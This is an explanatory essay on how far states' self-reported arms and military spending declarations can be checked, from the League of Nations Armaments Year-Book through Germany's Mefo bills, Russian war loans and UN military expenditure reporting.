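# Verifying self-reported arms and budget declarations: what can and cannot be checked

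## What states declare about arms and spending, and what checking means

An arms declaration is a government's statement to other governments about its own weapons or military spending. States have exchanged these statements since the 1920s, sometimes only to inform each other and sometimes to show that they have kept to a treaty's cap on weapons. In both cases, the other governments must decide how far to believe figures reported by a government that has an interest in what they are.

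The first general promise to exchange this information came in Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the organisation that the victors of the First World War set up to keep the peace. Its sixth paragraph, reprinted with notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, committed members to exchange "full and frank information" about the scale of their armaments, their military programmes and the industries they could use for war. It specified no form or date for the exchange and no way to check the information. Article 9 added a permanent commission to advise on carrying out the promise, but gave it no power to inspect.

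The promise led to a reference book. In July 1923 the League's Council decided that its permanent staff, the Secretariat, should publish a yearly volume on the world's armed forces, using only figures from official and public documents. In the introduction to the first volume, the League of Nations' *Armaments Year-Book* (1924), the Secretariat explained that waiting for every government to send in its own figures would have delayed publication indefinitely, and that almost every state already published most of the material, if only for reasons of domestic politics. The volume had thirty-one entries, counting the British Empire as one, including entries for the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany, which were not then League members. A full entry described the country's forces, defence budget and war industries, and listed its sources at the end.

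Some figures in the League of Nations' *Armaments Year-Book* came directly from governments. The entry on Albania, for instance, rests on two communications from 1923. By the last volume (1940), the Secretariat was using the official publications of more than sixty countries, and some governments were also sending it information directly.

The number of states that reported therefore depends on what counts as reporting. In *Promoting Further Openness and Transparency in Military Matters*, the United Nations (2010) counts sixty states that submitted defence budgets to the Year-Book between 1925 and 1931. But by the Secretariat's own account, officials in Geneva read published budgets, so some of the sixty may have appeared in the book without filling in a return. Fifty-five governments certainly made a declaration, sending details of their armaments to Geneva before the disarmament conference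 of 1932, according to the handbook *Essential Facts about the League of Nations* (League of Nations, 1933).

The Temporary Mixed Commission, an advisory body on disarmament whose report is reproduced in the Year-Book's 1924 introduction, thought that states could exchange facts that were already public, or that a foreign general staff could work out from public documents, without changing the military situation. It conceded that general staffs would learn almost nothing new. It hoped instead for a political gain, because staffs that received information openly would distrust each other less than staffs that had to obtain it by stealth, and an agreed record would let governments stop an alarmist press campaign early. *Data for Peace* (Lincove 2018) describes a sincere belief among supporters of disarmament that data could move public opinion and national leaders and help the League's negotiations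 along. *The Administrative Anatomy of Failure* (Ikonomou 2021) judges that the information produced by the League's Disarmament Section gave negotiators unreliable facts and the public unrealistic hopes, but the study ends in 1925 and so covers only the start of the series.

A short exchange in the British House of Commons, which Hansard (1934) records, catches the difficulty. Captain Cunningham-Reid pointed out that some League members had raised their arms spending by as much as 100 per cent in eight years, and asked whether members were really exchanging full and frank information. The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that the Year-Book drew on governments' communications and official publications, and that he had "no reason to suppose that the necessary information has not been forthcoming". The question concerned candour and the answer concerned delivery. (Nor did the rise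 in spending prove concealment, since a state can double its army budget and report every penny.)

In the 1940 preface, the Secretariat called its book's contents authentic because each volume listed its sources, almost all of them public, so readers could check the contents against them. This kind of check can catch copying mistakes made in Geneva, but it cannot show whether the war ministry that printed a figure had told the truth.

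### Correctness, completeness and comparability

A declaration is a statement by a state or company about its own weapons, materials, spending or activities, made to others under a rule or at their request. For example, Norland, an invented state, declares that it has 500 tanks at ten named depots and a defence budget of 10 billion crowns. Verification means testing the declaration against evidence that the declarer does not wholly control. Such evidence could come from a foreign officer's visit to the depots or a satellite photograph, but not from a second letter from Norland's defence minister. A report by Norland's own audit office falls somewhere in between, depending on how independent the office is.

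A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything that should have been declared. If visitors go to the ten depots Norland listed and count 500 tanks, the declaration is correct. They would get the same count if Norland kept another 60 tanks at an unlisted eleventh depot. To check completeness, visitors have to search places that are not on the list. A single undeclared tank would show that the list was incomplete, but finding none would not prove it complete, however many places they searched, because there could be tanks somewhere they had not looked.

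A spending declaration can also be incomplete even when every payment in it is genuine. Suppose Norland declares 10 billion crowns, and its closed accounts, the final record of what the treasury paid out in the year, confirm that the defence ministry spent that amount. But the interior ministry spent another 0.8 billion on an armed frontier corps, and a state oil fund paid 1.2 billion for imported tanks. If the reporting form asks for all military spending, the declaration leaves out 2 billion of the 12 billion total, or one sixth.

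Two parties' figures are comparable if they measure the same thing. Norland's neighbour declares a budget of 8 billion crowns, including 1.5 billion for soldiers' pensions, which Norland pays through its social ministry. On Norland's definition the neighbour spends 6.5 billion, so the gap between the two is 3.5 billion instead of 2 billion, though neither state has misreported anything. Such differences could be large. Some governments in the 1920s declared all the money their armies spent, while others first deducted receipts such as sales of old equipment. The League of Nations noted in its first volume that this choice alone changed the total of the British army budget for 1922–23 by £15 million. The Secretariat concluded that readers could not compare one country's defence figures with another's, and offered them as a guide to each country's own trend.

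### Four reasons why a figure can be wrong

Suppose that a foreign officer counts 540 tanks in Norland instead of the declared 500. The extra forty could have several explanations. A clerk may have made an honest error by working from last year's list and missing a late delivery. Or the two sides may define tanks differently. The forty may be hulls without guns, used to train drivers, which Norland's army has never called tanks. In that case, the remedy is to read the rule or write a better one. If the rule plainly covered the forty and Norland left them off the list, whether from neglect or by design, it is an omission. If the government stated that it had no other tanks while knowing that it did, it is a lie. An omission more easily becomes a lie when the form asks for a total, because leaving out a depot makes the total false, whereas every line in a list of depots can be true even if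 one depot is missing.

Telling an honest error, a difference of definition and a lie apart takes evidence beyond the count. Honest errors should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, so repeated errors that all lower the figure are suspicious. A government that made an honest error also has little reason to resist correcting it. A difference of definition usually becomes clear if the state has explained what it counted, which is one reason the United Nations paper of 2010 recommends that states attach concise explanations to their spending figures. Proving a lie requires evidence of what the government knew, such as an order to move tanks before a visit, and checkers seldom have such evidence.

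The League's volumes sometimes give neighbouring countries different lengths for the frontier they share, because the Secretariat copied each length from that country's own official documents. Neither country had an obvious reason to cheat. The entry on Albania lists two four-gun batteries as material in service, with a note that all the guns were still on order. A reader who skipped the note would have credited Albania with eight guns it did not yet have.

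Germany's case was more serious and easier to see. It published no military spending figures after 1935, so the League of Nations had to leave the yearly figures blank in its last volume. The League could print only a total from Hitler's speech of 1 September 1939, which was 90 thousand million Reichsmarks over six years. The Secretariat took this to include strategic roads, railways and other works with civilian uses. Readers could at least see from the blanks that figures were missing, but nobody could test the total because the speech neither defined it nor broke it down.

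Many gaps in states' declarations do not show whether a government left something out deliberately or understood the category differently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles military spending data from open sources, compared states' reports to the United Nations with other data and found that military pensions were the item most often missing. Some governments may think that pensions are not military spending, while others may know that the form asks for them and leave them out.

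### Publicity and limitation

The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), by the disarmament conference's budget experts, pairs the League negotiators' terms for the two uses of a declaration, publicity and limitation, in its review of earlier work. Under publicity, states declare figures for information only. Limitation adds a binding ceiling, and the declared figure serves as proof of compliance.

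Article 8 provides for both publicity, in its sixth paragraph on full and frank information, and limitation, in its fourth. Under the fourth paragraph, governments that had adopted plans for reducing their arms could not exceed the limits without the Council's agreement. The League never brought a general plan of this kind into force. Limits did bind the states defeated in the war, and the rules on proof were stricter for them because the peace treaties allowed the Council to order an investigation by majority vote. No such power of investigation supported the Year-Book. For countries whose forces a treaty had fixed, the 1924 volume listed only the treaty's restrictions, so a reader who looked up such an army found its permitted size rather than its actual size.

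Declared figures need to be checked more precisely when a treaty sets a ceiling than when they serve only publicity. If Norland declares 490 tanks and the best outside check is accurate to within 5 per cent, the true number may lie anywhere from 465 to 515. That is excellent for publicity, because a difference of 25 tanks would not change anyone's view of Norland. But if the ceiling is 500, the check cannot establish whether Norland has kept the treaty. A steady bias also does little harm to publicity. If Norland leaves pensions out of its declared spending every year, the figures still show the trend. A ceiling on spending applies to the level, so the full amount left out matters.

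Ceilings also change the incentives for reporting. A state that exceeds its ceiling admits a breach if it reports accurately, so the governments with the most to hide have the strongest reason to understate their figures. Their neighbours have limited their own forces in reliance on those figures, so a false declaration leaves them less secure. Governments also have reasons to distort figures that they declare only for publicity, overstating them to impress or understating them to reassure, but no state has given up weapons in exchange for those figures.

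The military spending reports that the United Nations collects from states grew out of a 1973 proposal to cut the military budgets of the Security Council's five permanent members by 10 per cent. The reporting form, a detailed grid of services and types of expenditure, was meant to prepare for such cuts, and in 1982 a group of experts recognised that a verification system might be necessary. Western governments wanted transparent and comparable figures before they would negotiate reductions, the Warsaw Pact states refused that condition, and the cuts never happened. The UN kept the detailed form as a way to make military spending public. An average of 23 states a year submitted reports in the 1980s, rising to 74 a year between 2001 and 2009. In about one in eight of the later reports, the country declared that it had no military spending.

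The table sets out the main regimes. Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026. The rows for these two treaties therefore give the rules as the parties agreed them.

| Regime | What states declare | Is reporting binding? | What check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations budget statements | Defence budgets | A general duty under Article 8, with no fixed form | Readers can trace figures to official publications; budget experts examined the returns for the 1932 conference |
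| United Nations spending reports | Military spending in the latest financial year, by service and type | No | None built in; outsiders can compare the reports with published budgets |
| United Nations Register of Conventional Arms | Exports and imports of major weapons; holdings and purchases from domestic makers if the state wishes | No | None built in; outsiders can compare the exporter's entry with the importer's |
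| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, by unit and place | Yes, with ceilings | Inspections on site; national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) |
| New START | Strategic missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Yes, with ceilings | Inspections on site; notifications of changes; national technical means |
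| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Yes, for states with a safeguards agreement | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who audit records, measure material and use seals and cameras |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and certain industrial chemicals | Yes | Inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
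| Biological Weapons Convention | Certain laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes | A political commitment, outside the treaty text | No inspectorate; states may consult one another or complain to the Security Council |

As the last column shows, whether inspectors check a declaration depends mostly on its purpose. States accepted foreign inspectors when a declaration had to prove that they were keeping to a ceiling, a ban or a pledge to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, but not when it was only for information. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, because it completely bans a class of weapons, yet its parties report to one another without inspectors, much as they report their budgets to the United Nations.

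## Spending that never enters the declared accounts

When Norland's oil fund paid 1.2 billion crowns for imported tanks, the payment did not appear in the treasury's closed accounts. This is off-budget spending, which serves the declared purpose but is paid for outside the declared accounts. The government may pay through a special fund, a state company or a bank, or it may delay paying its suppliers.

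An auditor usually starts from an entry in the accounts and looks for the contract, invoice and bank transfer behind it. Every entry in Norland's accounts would pass this check, because the treasury made each payment. The tanks have no entry, so the auditor has nothing to start from. To test whether accounts are complete, auditors can work in the other direction, from a delivery note or a tank in a shed to the payment that should match it. But they first need a reason to ask for access to the depot, the oil fund's books or the foreign seller's books, and then they need to get that access.

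### Germany's Mefo bills

In 1933 the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to rearm, and the law restricted the credit that its central bank, the Reichsbank, could create. Haas, Reimer and colleagues, who study Germany's disguised borrowing between 1933 and 1945, describe how the bank's new president, Hjalmar Schacht, got around both restrictions to pay for rearmament. Five leading German companies founded the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (metallurgical research company), or Mefo, a letterbox company with a capital of 1 million Reichsmarks. Staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it.

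An arms maker that had delivered guns worth 1 million Reichsmarks billed Mefo instead of the treasury. It drew a bill of exchange, which is a written order to pay a stated sum on a later date, and Mefo became the debtor by accepting it. The arms maker could then sell the bill to its bank for its face value minus the interest up to the due date. At 4 per cent a year, a three-month bill for 1 million would have brought in 990,000 at once. The bank ran little risk, since the German government guaranteed the bill and the Reichsbank was prepared to buy it. When the bill came due, the holder could extend it instead of collecting, and repeated extensions let the government put off repayment for years. No payment appeared in the budget, although the army had received the guns and the arms maker had been paid.

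Mefo kept accepting bills until the spring of 1938, when they totaled 12 billion Reichsmarks, 12,000 times the company's capital. The bills appeared in neither the budget nor the Reichsbank's published statements. Grey Dynamics' *The Economics of War* puts the debt Germany officially reported in 1938 at 19 billion. If that figure is right, including the bills would have raised it by nearly two thirds.

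The share of rearmament that Mefo bills financed depends on which spending total is used. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, states that they financed about half of weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936. Their share of all military spending must have been lower, because armies also pay for soldiers, food and barracks. The 12 billion Reichsmarks in Mefo bills is about 13 per cent of Hitler's untestable total of 90 billion.

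Until 1935, Germany published spending totals that left out the Mefo bills, which were paying for about half of its new weapons. The League of Nations' Armaments Year-Book then left the German figures blank, which was less misleading than printing an incomplete total.

### The League's rules on unpaid deliveries

The League's budget experts had foreseen much of this. In 1933, the year Mefo was founded, they were working out how a treaty could cap military spending. They wanted the cap to apply to payments, because closed accounts recorded payments. Ordinary arrears did not worry them, since if an army always pays for December's deliveries in January, a cap on a year's payments still covers twelve months of deliveries. But a state that deliberately lengthened the delay could take in more arms than its cap allowed and pay for them in later years. The experts thought the cap itself might tempt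 governments to do this.

They proposed that each state should promise not to use credit purchases or deferred payments, "in any form whatsoever", to acquire more arms than it could have had by paying on time. Each year it would also have to subtract the value of deliveries still unpaid from the amount it was allowed to pay out. For a cap covering the four years from 1934 to 1937, the test was:

P(1934) + P(1935) + P(1936) + P(1937) + R(1937) − R(1933) ≤ L

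Here P is what the state paid in each year, R is what it owed at the end of a year for goods and services already received, and L is the four-year limit. Suppose Norland has a limit of 40 billion crowns and pays out 38 billion over the four years. If it owed suppliers 1 billion at the start and 6 billion at the end, it received goods and services worth 38 + 6 − 1 = 43 billion crowns, so it broke the limit even though its payments stayed below it.

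The P figures could come from audited accounts, but the R figures could not, because very few states' accounts showed them. The experts noted that a government always knows what it owes, but that outsiders usually could not verify the amount unless every state changed its accounting system. They therefore asked governments to declare unpaid deliveries in a separate table, which the treaty's supervisors could compare with payments made in later years.

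In a trial on real returns, twenty-one of the twenty-seven states whose documents the experts examined wrote "Nil" in an early version of the table. The United States and Norway entered figures only because they had misread the heading. Poland bought on credit but entered nothing because it had no unpaid deliveries that year. The experts counted four states that bought on credit, but they admitted that the returns gave them no sound basis for an opinion.

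The promise on deferred payments fits the Mefo bills well, although no treaty ever brought these rules into force, so they never bound Germany. The army had received the guns, the government had guaranteed the debt but had not paid for them, and the delay allowed it to buy more. German officials could have replied that the government owed the arms makers nothing, because Mefo was the debtor and the banks had already paid. The experts had described a similar arrangement, in which a supplier passes his claim against the state to a bank that agrees to wait, and they observed that the material could arrive without any payment in that year's accounts. Mefo added a company between the state and the bank, but the words "in any form whatsoever" were broad enough to include it.

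A rule that the experts proposed on subsidies would have been less useful. It called for states to explain any subsidies to arms firms, or shares in them, that they had left out of their declared spending. Private companies had put up Mefo's capital, and the state contributed a guarantee, which is neither a subsidy nor a shareholding. Another proposed rule covered credit to private arms makers, but only when they were selling to foreign governments.

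The experts also considered whether a government could pay for arms with Treasury bonds outside the budget and later redeem them as ordinary public debt, so that no payment for arms would appear in its accounts. They had no information that any state did this. Germany had been paying for public works with a similar instrument, the Öffa bill, since May 1932. According to Wikipedia's *Oeffa bills*, it was the model for Mefo. The experts had no particular reason to look at the Öffa bill because it was a civilian scheme.

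The experts argued that governments would buy on credit only exceptionally, because the supplier would have to borrow while waiting for payment and would charge the state for it. They were too hopeful that this expense would deter governments. Because the Reichsbank stood behind the bills, German arms makers did not have to wait. The experts were right that the debts would eventually fall due, but Germany had the weapons by then.

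An inspector with only the German budget and the closed accounts would have found nothing wrong. To suspect a breach, he would have needed to see what the factories were delivering, estimate its price and compare the total with the declared payments. A rough estimate would have been enough, since about half of the purchases were missing from the accounts. To prove how Germany was paying, he would have needed Mefo's own books, the guarantee, or the unpublished list of bills in the Reichsbank's vaults. Any one of these would have been hard to explain away, given how little capital the company had. Germany was unlikely to show them to anyone, and it would have filled in the experts' table of unpaid deliveries itself.

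### Russian bank loans since 2022

Economists are arguing over whether Russia is doing something similar. In January 2025 Craig Kennedy of Harvard's Davis Center, a former investment banker, claimed that Russia was paying for a large part of its war in Ukraine with bank loans to military suppliers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's war spending may be twice its military budget, risking economic collapse* (2025) quotes his estimate that compulsory loans to these suppliers came to $210–250 billion. That is roughly as much as the official defence budget for the same period.

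His evidence is in *Russia's Hidden War Debt (full report)*, on his site Navigating Russia. The firmest part is a legal amendment that President Putin signed on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began. It obliges authorised banks to lend to defence contractors on terms that the government sets. The law had a precedent in the state-guaranteed loans that Russian banks made to arms makers from the end of 2010. Many of these borrowers could not repay, and from 2016 the state bailed them out almost every year through classified parts of the budget.

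The rest of the case is circumstantial. Between July 2022 and November 2024, Russian companies' debts grew by 36.6 trillion roubles ($446 billion), or 71 per cent, which was seven times what the state borrowed. Debt grew 2.7 times faster in fifteen industries that Kennedy classes as war-related than in the others. When the central bank raised its main interest rate from 7.5 to 21 per cent, companies that borrowed at market rates held back, but those with state-backed preferential loans kept borrowing. The central bank linked these borrowers to state contracts but did not identify the contracts as military, and it has no complete figures on preferential lending.

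The main reply came within days from Kolyandr and Prokopenko, two economists who write for the Russian news outlet The Bell. In *No, Russia is not on the verge of a banking crisis*, they put the growth in corporate loans since 2022 at no more than $300 billion, citing the central bank. They argued that about two thirds of that came from companies replacing foreign-currency debt with rouble debt. If so, only about $100 billion is left, which is less than Kennedy's estimate. They added that most subsidised loans had gone to housing developers, and that a war costing 16 per cent of national income would have visibly reduced civilian production.

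*Strong growth in Russian bank lending continued last year* (2025), published by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Russian companies' foreign debt fell by about $122 billion between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, and that they paid some of this off from their own cash. Refinancing foreign debt can therefore explain at most about 40 per cent of a $300 billion increase. Companies also converted foreign-currency loans from Russian banks into roubles, but that does not add to total lending, so the two-thirds figure looks too high.

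The same review casts more doubt on Kennedy's figure. It estimates that industries directly supporting the war held a little less than 10 per cent of all corporate loans. That was under 9 trillion roubles at the end of 2024, including whatever they had borrowed before the invasion. Kennedy's $210–250 billion is about 17 to 20 trillion roubles at the exchange rate he uses, so most of it must lie outside the arms industry. Only four of his fifteen industries make arms. The other eleven supply goods and services that the war needs but that civilians may also buy. Nobody outside the banks can tell how much of a loan to such a company went into war work, and I expect that even someone who could read the contracts could give only a wide range.

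Kolyandr and Prokopenko object to adding the loans to official spending because the budget already includes the credit subsidies. That holds for the interest that the state pays on a borrower's behalf, but whether the loan itself is extra military spending depends on how it is repaid. If a factory borrows to build tanks and the defence ministry pays the full price on delivery, the factory can repay the bank. The budget then shows the whole cost, and adding the loan would count the tanks twice. If the ministry pays too little and the factory can never repay, the loan has covered part of the price and is hidden military spending. Econbrowser (2025), an economics blog, discusses the loans as contingent liabilities, debts that the state has to meet only if the borrower fails to. SITE (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies the region's economies, likewise describes them as state-directed and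 implicitly guaranteed.

The law and the earlier bailouts are good evidence that the channel exists, but they do not establish Kennedy's figure, which depends on how many of the loans will go bad. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, describes a European intelligence report from June 2026 that estimated 10 per cent of Russian corporate loans might not be repaid. That estimate covers all companies, however, and the report's compilers were writing while the European Union was considering new sanctions.

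More of the cost of Russia's war has lately appeared in the budget. Growth in corporate lending slowed to 12 per cent in 2025, according to BOFIT's *Growth in bank lending slowed last year in Russia* (2026). *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) puts military spending in the federal budget at about 16 trillion roubles for 2025. Spending was meant to fall to 14.9 trillion in 2026, but Kluge (2026) calculates in *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* that it reached 10.7 trillion in the first half of the year, up 30 per cent. Russia may have moved costs from the banks to the budget, but high interest rates and a more expensive war would produce the same figures.

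Much of this budget spending is secret but still counted in Russia's published total. In the 2025 budget as amended that June, 12.5 trillion of the 42.3 trillion roubles were classified. Analysts could therefore see how much money was classified, but not what it was for. They have no such total for the loans. They do have the central bank's lending figures by industry, which first led Kennedy to investigate, whereas the Reichsbank kept the Mefo bills out of its published statements.

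### The US Defense Department's failed audits

A government can also get its figures wrong without hiding anything. The US Defense Department has undergone a full financial audit every year since 2018 and has never passed. All eight audits, including the latest for the year to September 2025, ended in a disclaimer of opinion. This means the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether the department's financial statements were right, not that they found them false.

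Much of the trouble is that auditors have repeatedly been unable to establish whether the department's records of its equipment and stores are complete, or what the items are worth. For example, the department has had no reliable figure for the pool of F-35 fighter parts that contractors hold on its behalf. Congress has given it until the end of 2028 to obtain a clean audit opinion.

None of this is good evidence of a secret arms budget. The US Treasury keeps its own record of the money it pays out, so the department is not the only source for its total spending, and a government trying to hide spending would be unlikely to publish its auditors' complaints every year. The people who ran Mefo, by contrast, could have known exactly how much they were hiding. But good faith would not have been enough to satisfy the League's experts. They wanted a table of unpaid deliveries, and they assumed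 that every government knew how much it owed for goods and services it had already received. The department's record of that figure, called accounts payable, is among the weaknesses that American auditors have reported over the years.

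## Whether declared budgets can be compared

Suppose that Norland and a second invented state, Estria, recorded every military payment in their published accounts. Each would know what the other had spent, but not how their armies compared, because the same sum can buy very different forces in different countries. This matters most when a treaty limits spending instead of weapons.

A single cap on military spending can cover weapons that limits on specific types miss. Under a treaty that caps tanks at 500, a government can still build heavier tanks, or gun carriers that fall just outside the treaty's definition of a tank, but the money spent on them would count toward a spending cap. A spending cap misses weapons that an army already has in store and most of the value of conscripts, who serve for little or no pay. The League of Nations' budget experts knew of both gaps and accepted them.

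A common ceiling is also based on the premise that equal sums buy roughly equal arms. The League's experts examined this premise in 1933 and rejected it.

### Pay, prices and exchange rates

The experts began with currencies, imagining that Britain spent £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in each of two successive years. The second year began in October 1931, just after Britain left the gold standard and the pound fell. In dollars, the British budget dropped from 483 million to 360 million while the French one stayed at 490 million, so two nearly equal budgets became a French lead of more than a third. In pounds, the British budget stayed the same and the French one appeared to rise by nearly 39 per cent. Yet each budget still bought about the same arms, because prices inside both countries had hardly moved.

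Differences in pay also make budgets hard to compare. A professional army has to offer wages that attract volunteers, while a conscript army does not, so the same number of soldiers can cost far more in one country than in another. Shortening conscripts' service does not always save money, because the army may then need civilians for its offices and more professionals to train recruits. Food, clothing and lodging also vary with a country's climate and standard of living.

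The experts expected weapon prices to differ less between countries than pay did, but they could not check this because they were unable to obtain the prices different countries paid for warships, guns and machine guns. Prices varied even within Britain, where two torpedo boats from the naval dockyard at Portsmouth cost about £226 a ton and two from the private firm Vickers cost about £200 a ton.

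Like the League's Secretariat in 1924, they were more hopeful about comparing one country's figures from year to year. If its military organisation, pay and prices stayed much the same, and it filled in its return (a uniform table called the Model Statement) by the same rules, changes in spending would give a good idea of changes in its armaments. Even then, a reader would have to know what the money had bought. A state that finished a naval base could spend part of the saving on guns for it the next year, so its armaments would grow while its budget shrank. An army that lived off its stocks and later replaced only some of them would show the opposite pattern.

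One of the experts, Major-General Barberis, thought his colleagues had gone slightly too far. He argued that two countries could usefully compare budgets if their currencies had kept the same relative purchasing power, their armies were organised alike and their soldiers lived equally well. If these conditions were not met, a comparison would still be of some interest if one could work out how much each difference contributed to the gap between the budgets. This seems right, since a comparison with a known margin of error is better than none, although it may be too rough for a treaty.

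### How a conversion can reverse a ranking

Economists try to correct for price differences with a purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate calculated from what the same goods cost in two countries. Suppose Norland's budget is 10 billion crowns, Estria's is 30 billion dinars, and one crown buys four dinars on the currency market. Each state spends half its budget on soldiers and half on new tanks, and their soldiers and tanks are of equal quality.

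| | Norland | Estria |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a soldier | 50,000 crowns | 60,000 dinars |
| Price of a tank | 25 million crowns | 100 million dinars |
| Soldiers paid for | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Tanks bought in the year | 200 | 150 |
| Budget at the market exchange rate | 10 billion crowns | 7.5 billion crowns |
| Budget at Norland's military prices | 10 billion crowns | 16.25 billion crowns |

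At the market exchange rate, Norland spends a third more than Estria. But at Norland's prices, Estria's soldiers would cost 12.5 billion crowns and its tanks 3.75 billion, making Estria's budget more than 60 per cent larger than Norland's. The market rate reflects goods and money that cross the border. In this example, it matches the price of tanks but understates what Estria gets for its soldiers' pay.

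Comparing purchasing power does not give a single answer either. At Estria's prices, Norland's forces would cost 26 billion dinars, so Estria's lead shrinks to about 15 per cent. Both calculations are correct. They differ because soldiers are cheap relative to tanks in Estria, and Estria has bought more of what it gets cheaply. Negotiators could average the two results, but they would first have to agree on the average and on whether an Estrian soldier is worth as much as a Norlandic one. They would also need each government's military prices, which are further declarations to check.

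### The Soviet proposal of 1973

The United Nations took up the League's problem of comparing military budgets because of a Soviet proposal to cut them by a percentage, which seemed to make comparison unnecessary. *United Nations Efforts to Reduce Military Expenditures* (2019), by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, traces the idea to 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed that it and three other major powers cut their military budgets by 10 to 15 per cent. The General Assembly rejected the proposal. In September 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council cut their budgets by 10 per cent over the next financial year and give part of the savings to developing countries. The Assembly approved this proposal by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions.

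Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The other four permanent members refused to join the committee that was supposed to distribute the money, and it never formally met. The United States objected that states had no standard way to measure military spending and no way to verify a cut. It also saw no use in linking a country's duty to give aid to the size of its military budget.

Mexico feared that the Soviet proposal would achieve nothing, so it had the Assembly also commission a study of the technical questions. The experts concluded in 1974 that states had to agree on what a military budget included before they could negotiate reductions. In 1976 a second group designed a reporting form, or matrix. Its columns divided spending among land, naval, air and other forces, and its rows separated operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development, each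 further subdivided.

A panel of budget specialists then tried the form on figures from 14 states with different budgeting systems, none of them from the Eastern bloc. The panel judged the form practical and proposed small changes. In December 1980 the Assembly recommended that every member fill in the form each year, and the first returns arrived in 1981.

### Why the two sides could not agree

Western governments insisted on comparable figures before any cuts, because a cut in a number that each state defined for itself might mean little. They saw regular reports on a common form as the first step towards figures that would be worth limiting. The Soviet Union called the studies complex and contradictory, and considered them a distraction from the political decision to spend less. It also complained that they served only to compare states' military potential.

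The Soviet case was stronger than it may appear, because a percentage cut does not require an exchange rate. If Norland and Estria each cut both halves of their budgets by a tenth, Norland gives up 10,000 soldiers and 20 new tanks, and Estria gives up 25,000 soldiers and 15 new tanks. The ratio between their forces stays the same, whatever a dinar is worth. In 1978 Soviet diplomats sought wording that allowed percentage cuts, to answer the Western objection that budgets were not comparable.

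But even a percentage cut needs a budget figure that covers the same things before and after. A government could meet a 10 per cent target by moving a tenth of its military budget to a civilian ministry. Western governments could not easily have ruled this out in the Soviet case, since their own estimates of Soviet military spending were far higher than the published budget. Inflation can also give equal percentage cuts different real effects. If military prices rise by 8 per cent in Norland while Estria holds its prices fixed, a 10 per cent cut in money reduces what Norland can buy by about 17 per cent and what Estria can buy by 10 per cent.

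So the West was right to ask for an agreed definition and some means of checking, but it did not need a perfect conversion of roubles into dollars to discuss a percentage cut. It was also unclear whether better figures would have brought cuts. In 1979 the United States supported a resolution on freezing and reducing military budgets but stated that "no limitation is practicable" in the circumstances of the time. The Soviet Union had some reason to suspect that the West was delaying. But it wanted to negotiate an agreement that did not require verification, which would have left other states to take its budget figures on trust.

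Another group of experts examined both problems in 1981 and 1982. It found market exchange rates inadequate for comparing military budgets and recommended purchasing-power parities for each state's military sector, with price indexes to remove inflation. It also concluded that verification would have to cover physical quantities, such as the numbers of soldiers and weapons, as well as economic data. This weakened the case for limiting spending at all, because if inspectors have to count soldiers and weapons to confirm a budget, a treaty could limit those directly.

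In 1985 another group showed that military purchasing power parities were feasible. It calculated them for 1982, using data from a limited number of states, and extended the results to 1980 and 1981. The military price indexes differed from the general civilian ones, so analysts could not simply use parities calculated from household goods. The UN never made the calculation regularly. The Soviet Union, whose budget mattered most to the negotiations, had not yet submitted a return that the parities could be applied to.

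Meanwhile the Disarmament Commission, a body in which all UN members discuss disarmament, was drafting principles for budget cuts. By 1986 its members had agreed on almost all of the text, but not on a paragraph about transparency, comparability and reliable data. They still had not agreed on it in 1989, when Romania submitted the principles to the General Assembly with the reference to the reporting form removed. The Assembly adopted them over Western objections.

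At the same session, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote a resolution that accepted the form as a way of making military spending public. The Soviet Union submitted its first return in 1990. The West had the openness it had demanded as a condition for negotiating cuts, but neither side pursued them. UNODA's history covers the thirty years after that session, during which no state made another proposal under the Assembly's agenda item on reducing budgets.

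### Voluntary reporting since 1990

The form remained in use as a way to make military spending public, but most states ignored it at first. Romania reported in the mid-1980s, unlike its Warsaw Pact allies. Even in the 1990s, the UN received an average of only 32 returns a year. That average more than doubled in the next decade, after UN officials had begun holding regional workshops and added a simplified form. The UN found that by 2010, 124 of its 192 members had reported at least once, but only 30 had reported every year from 2001 to 2009.

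Participation then fell sharply. The Secretary-General publishes the returns in a yearly report. One edition, the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2012), had figures from 30 governments. The 2017 edition had 41 and the 2021 edition 40. Late returns may account for some of the drop, but the UN had also lost the donor money that paid for its workshops. Participation has since recovered. The newest edition, published in July 2025, contains 62 returns, and UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) puts the final count for 2025 at 66, about a third of UN members.

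The report appeared under the agenda item "Reduction of military budgets", but France was the only permanent member of the Security Council among those 62 governments. Only 23 of the returns used the full matrix. Seven governments gave a single total, and eight are listed as having no military spending. Those eight include Kuwait and Liberia, both of which have armed forces. Either the two governments submitted empty returns or the UN recorded their returns in the wrong column.

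Secrecy explains only part of the low participation. SIPRI looked at 90 states that had reported to the UN for no more than one of the years from 2002 to 2008. It found nothing online for 21 of them and only a total for another 25, but 16 published enough detail to complete at least the simplified form. Many governments that did not report to the UN also gave figures to the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, perhaps because those institutions lend money. The UN and SIPRI now try to make reporting easier. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* describes a workshop in April 2026 where SIPRI's specialists showed how officials could fill in the return from budget documents their governments had already published. Returns prepared this way are convenient but add little to what outsiders could already find.

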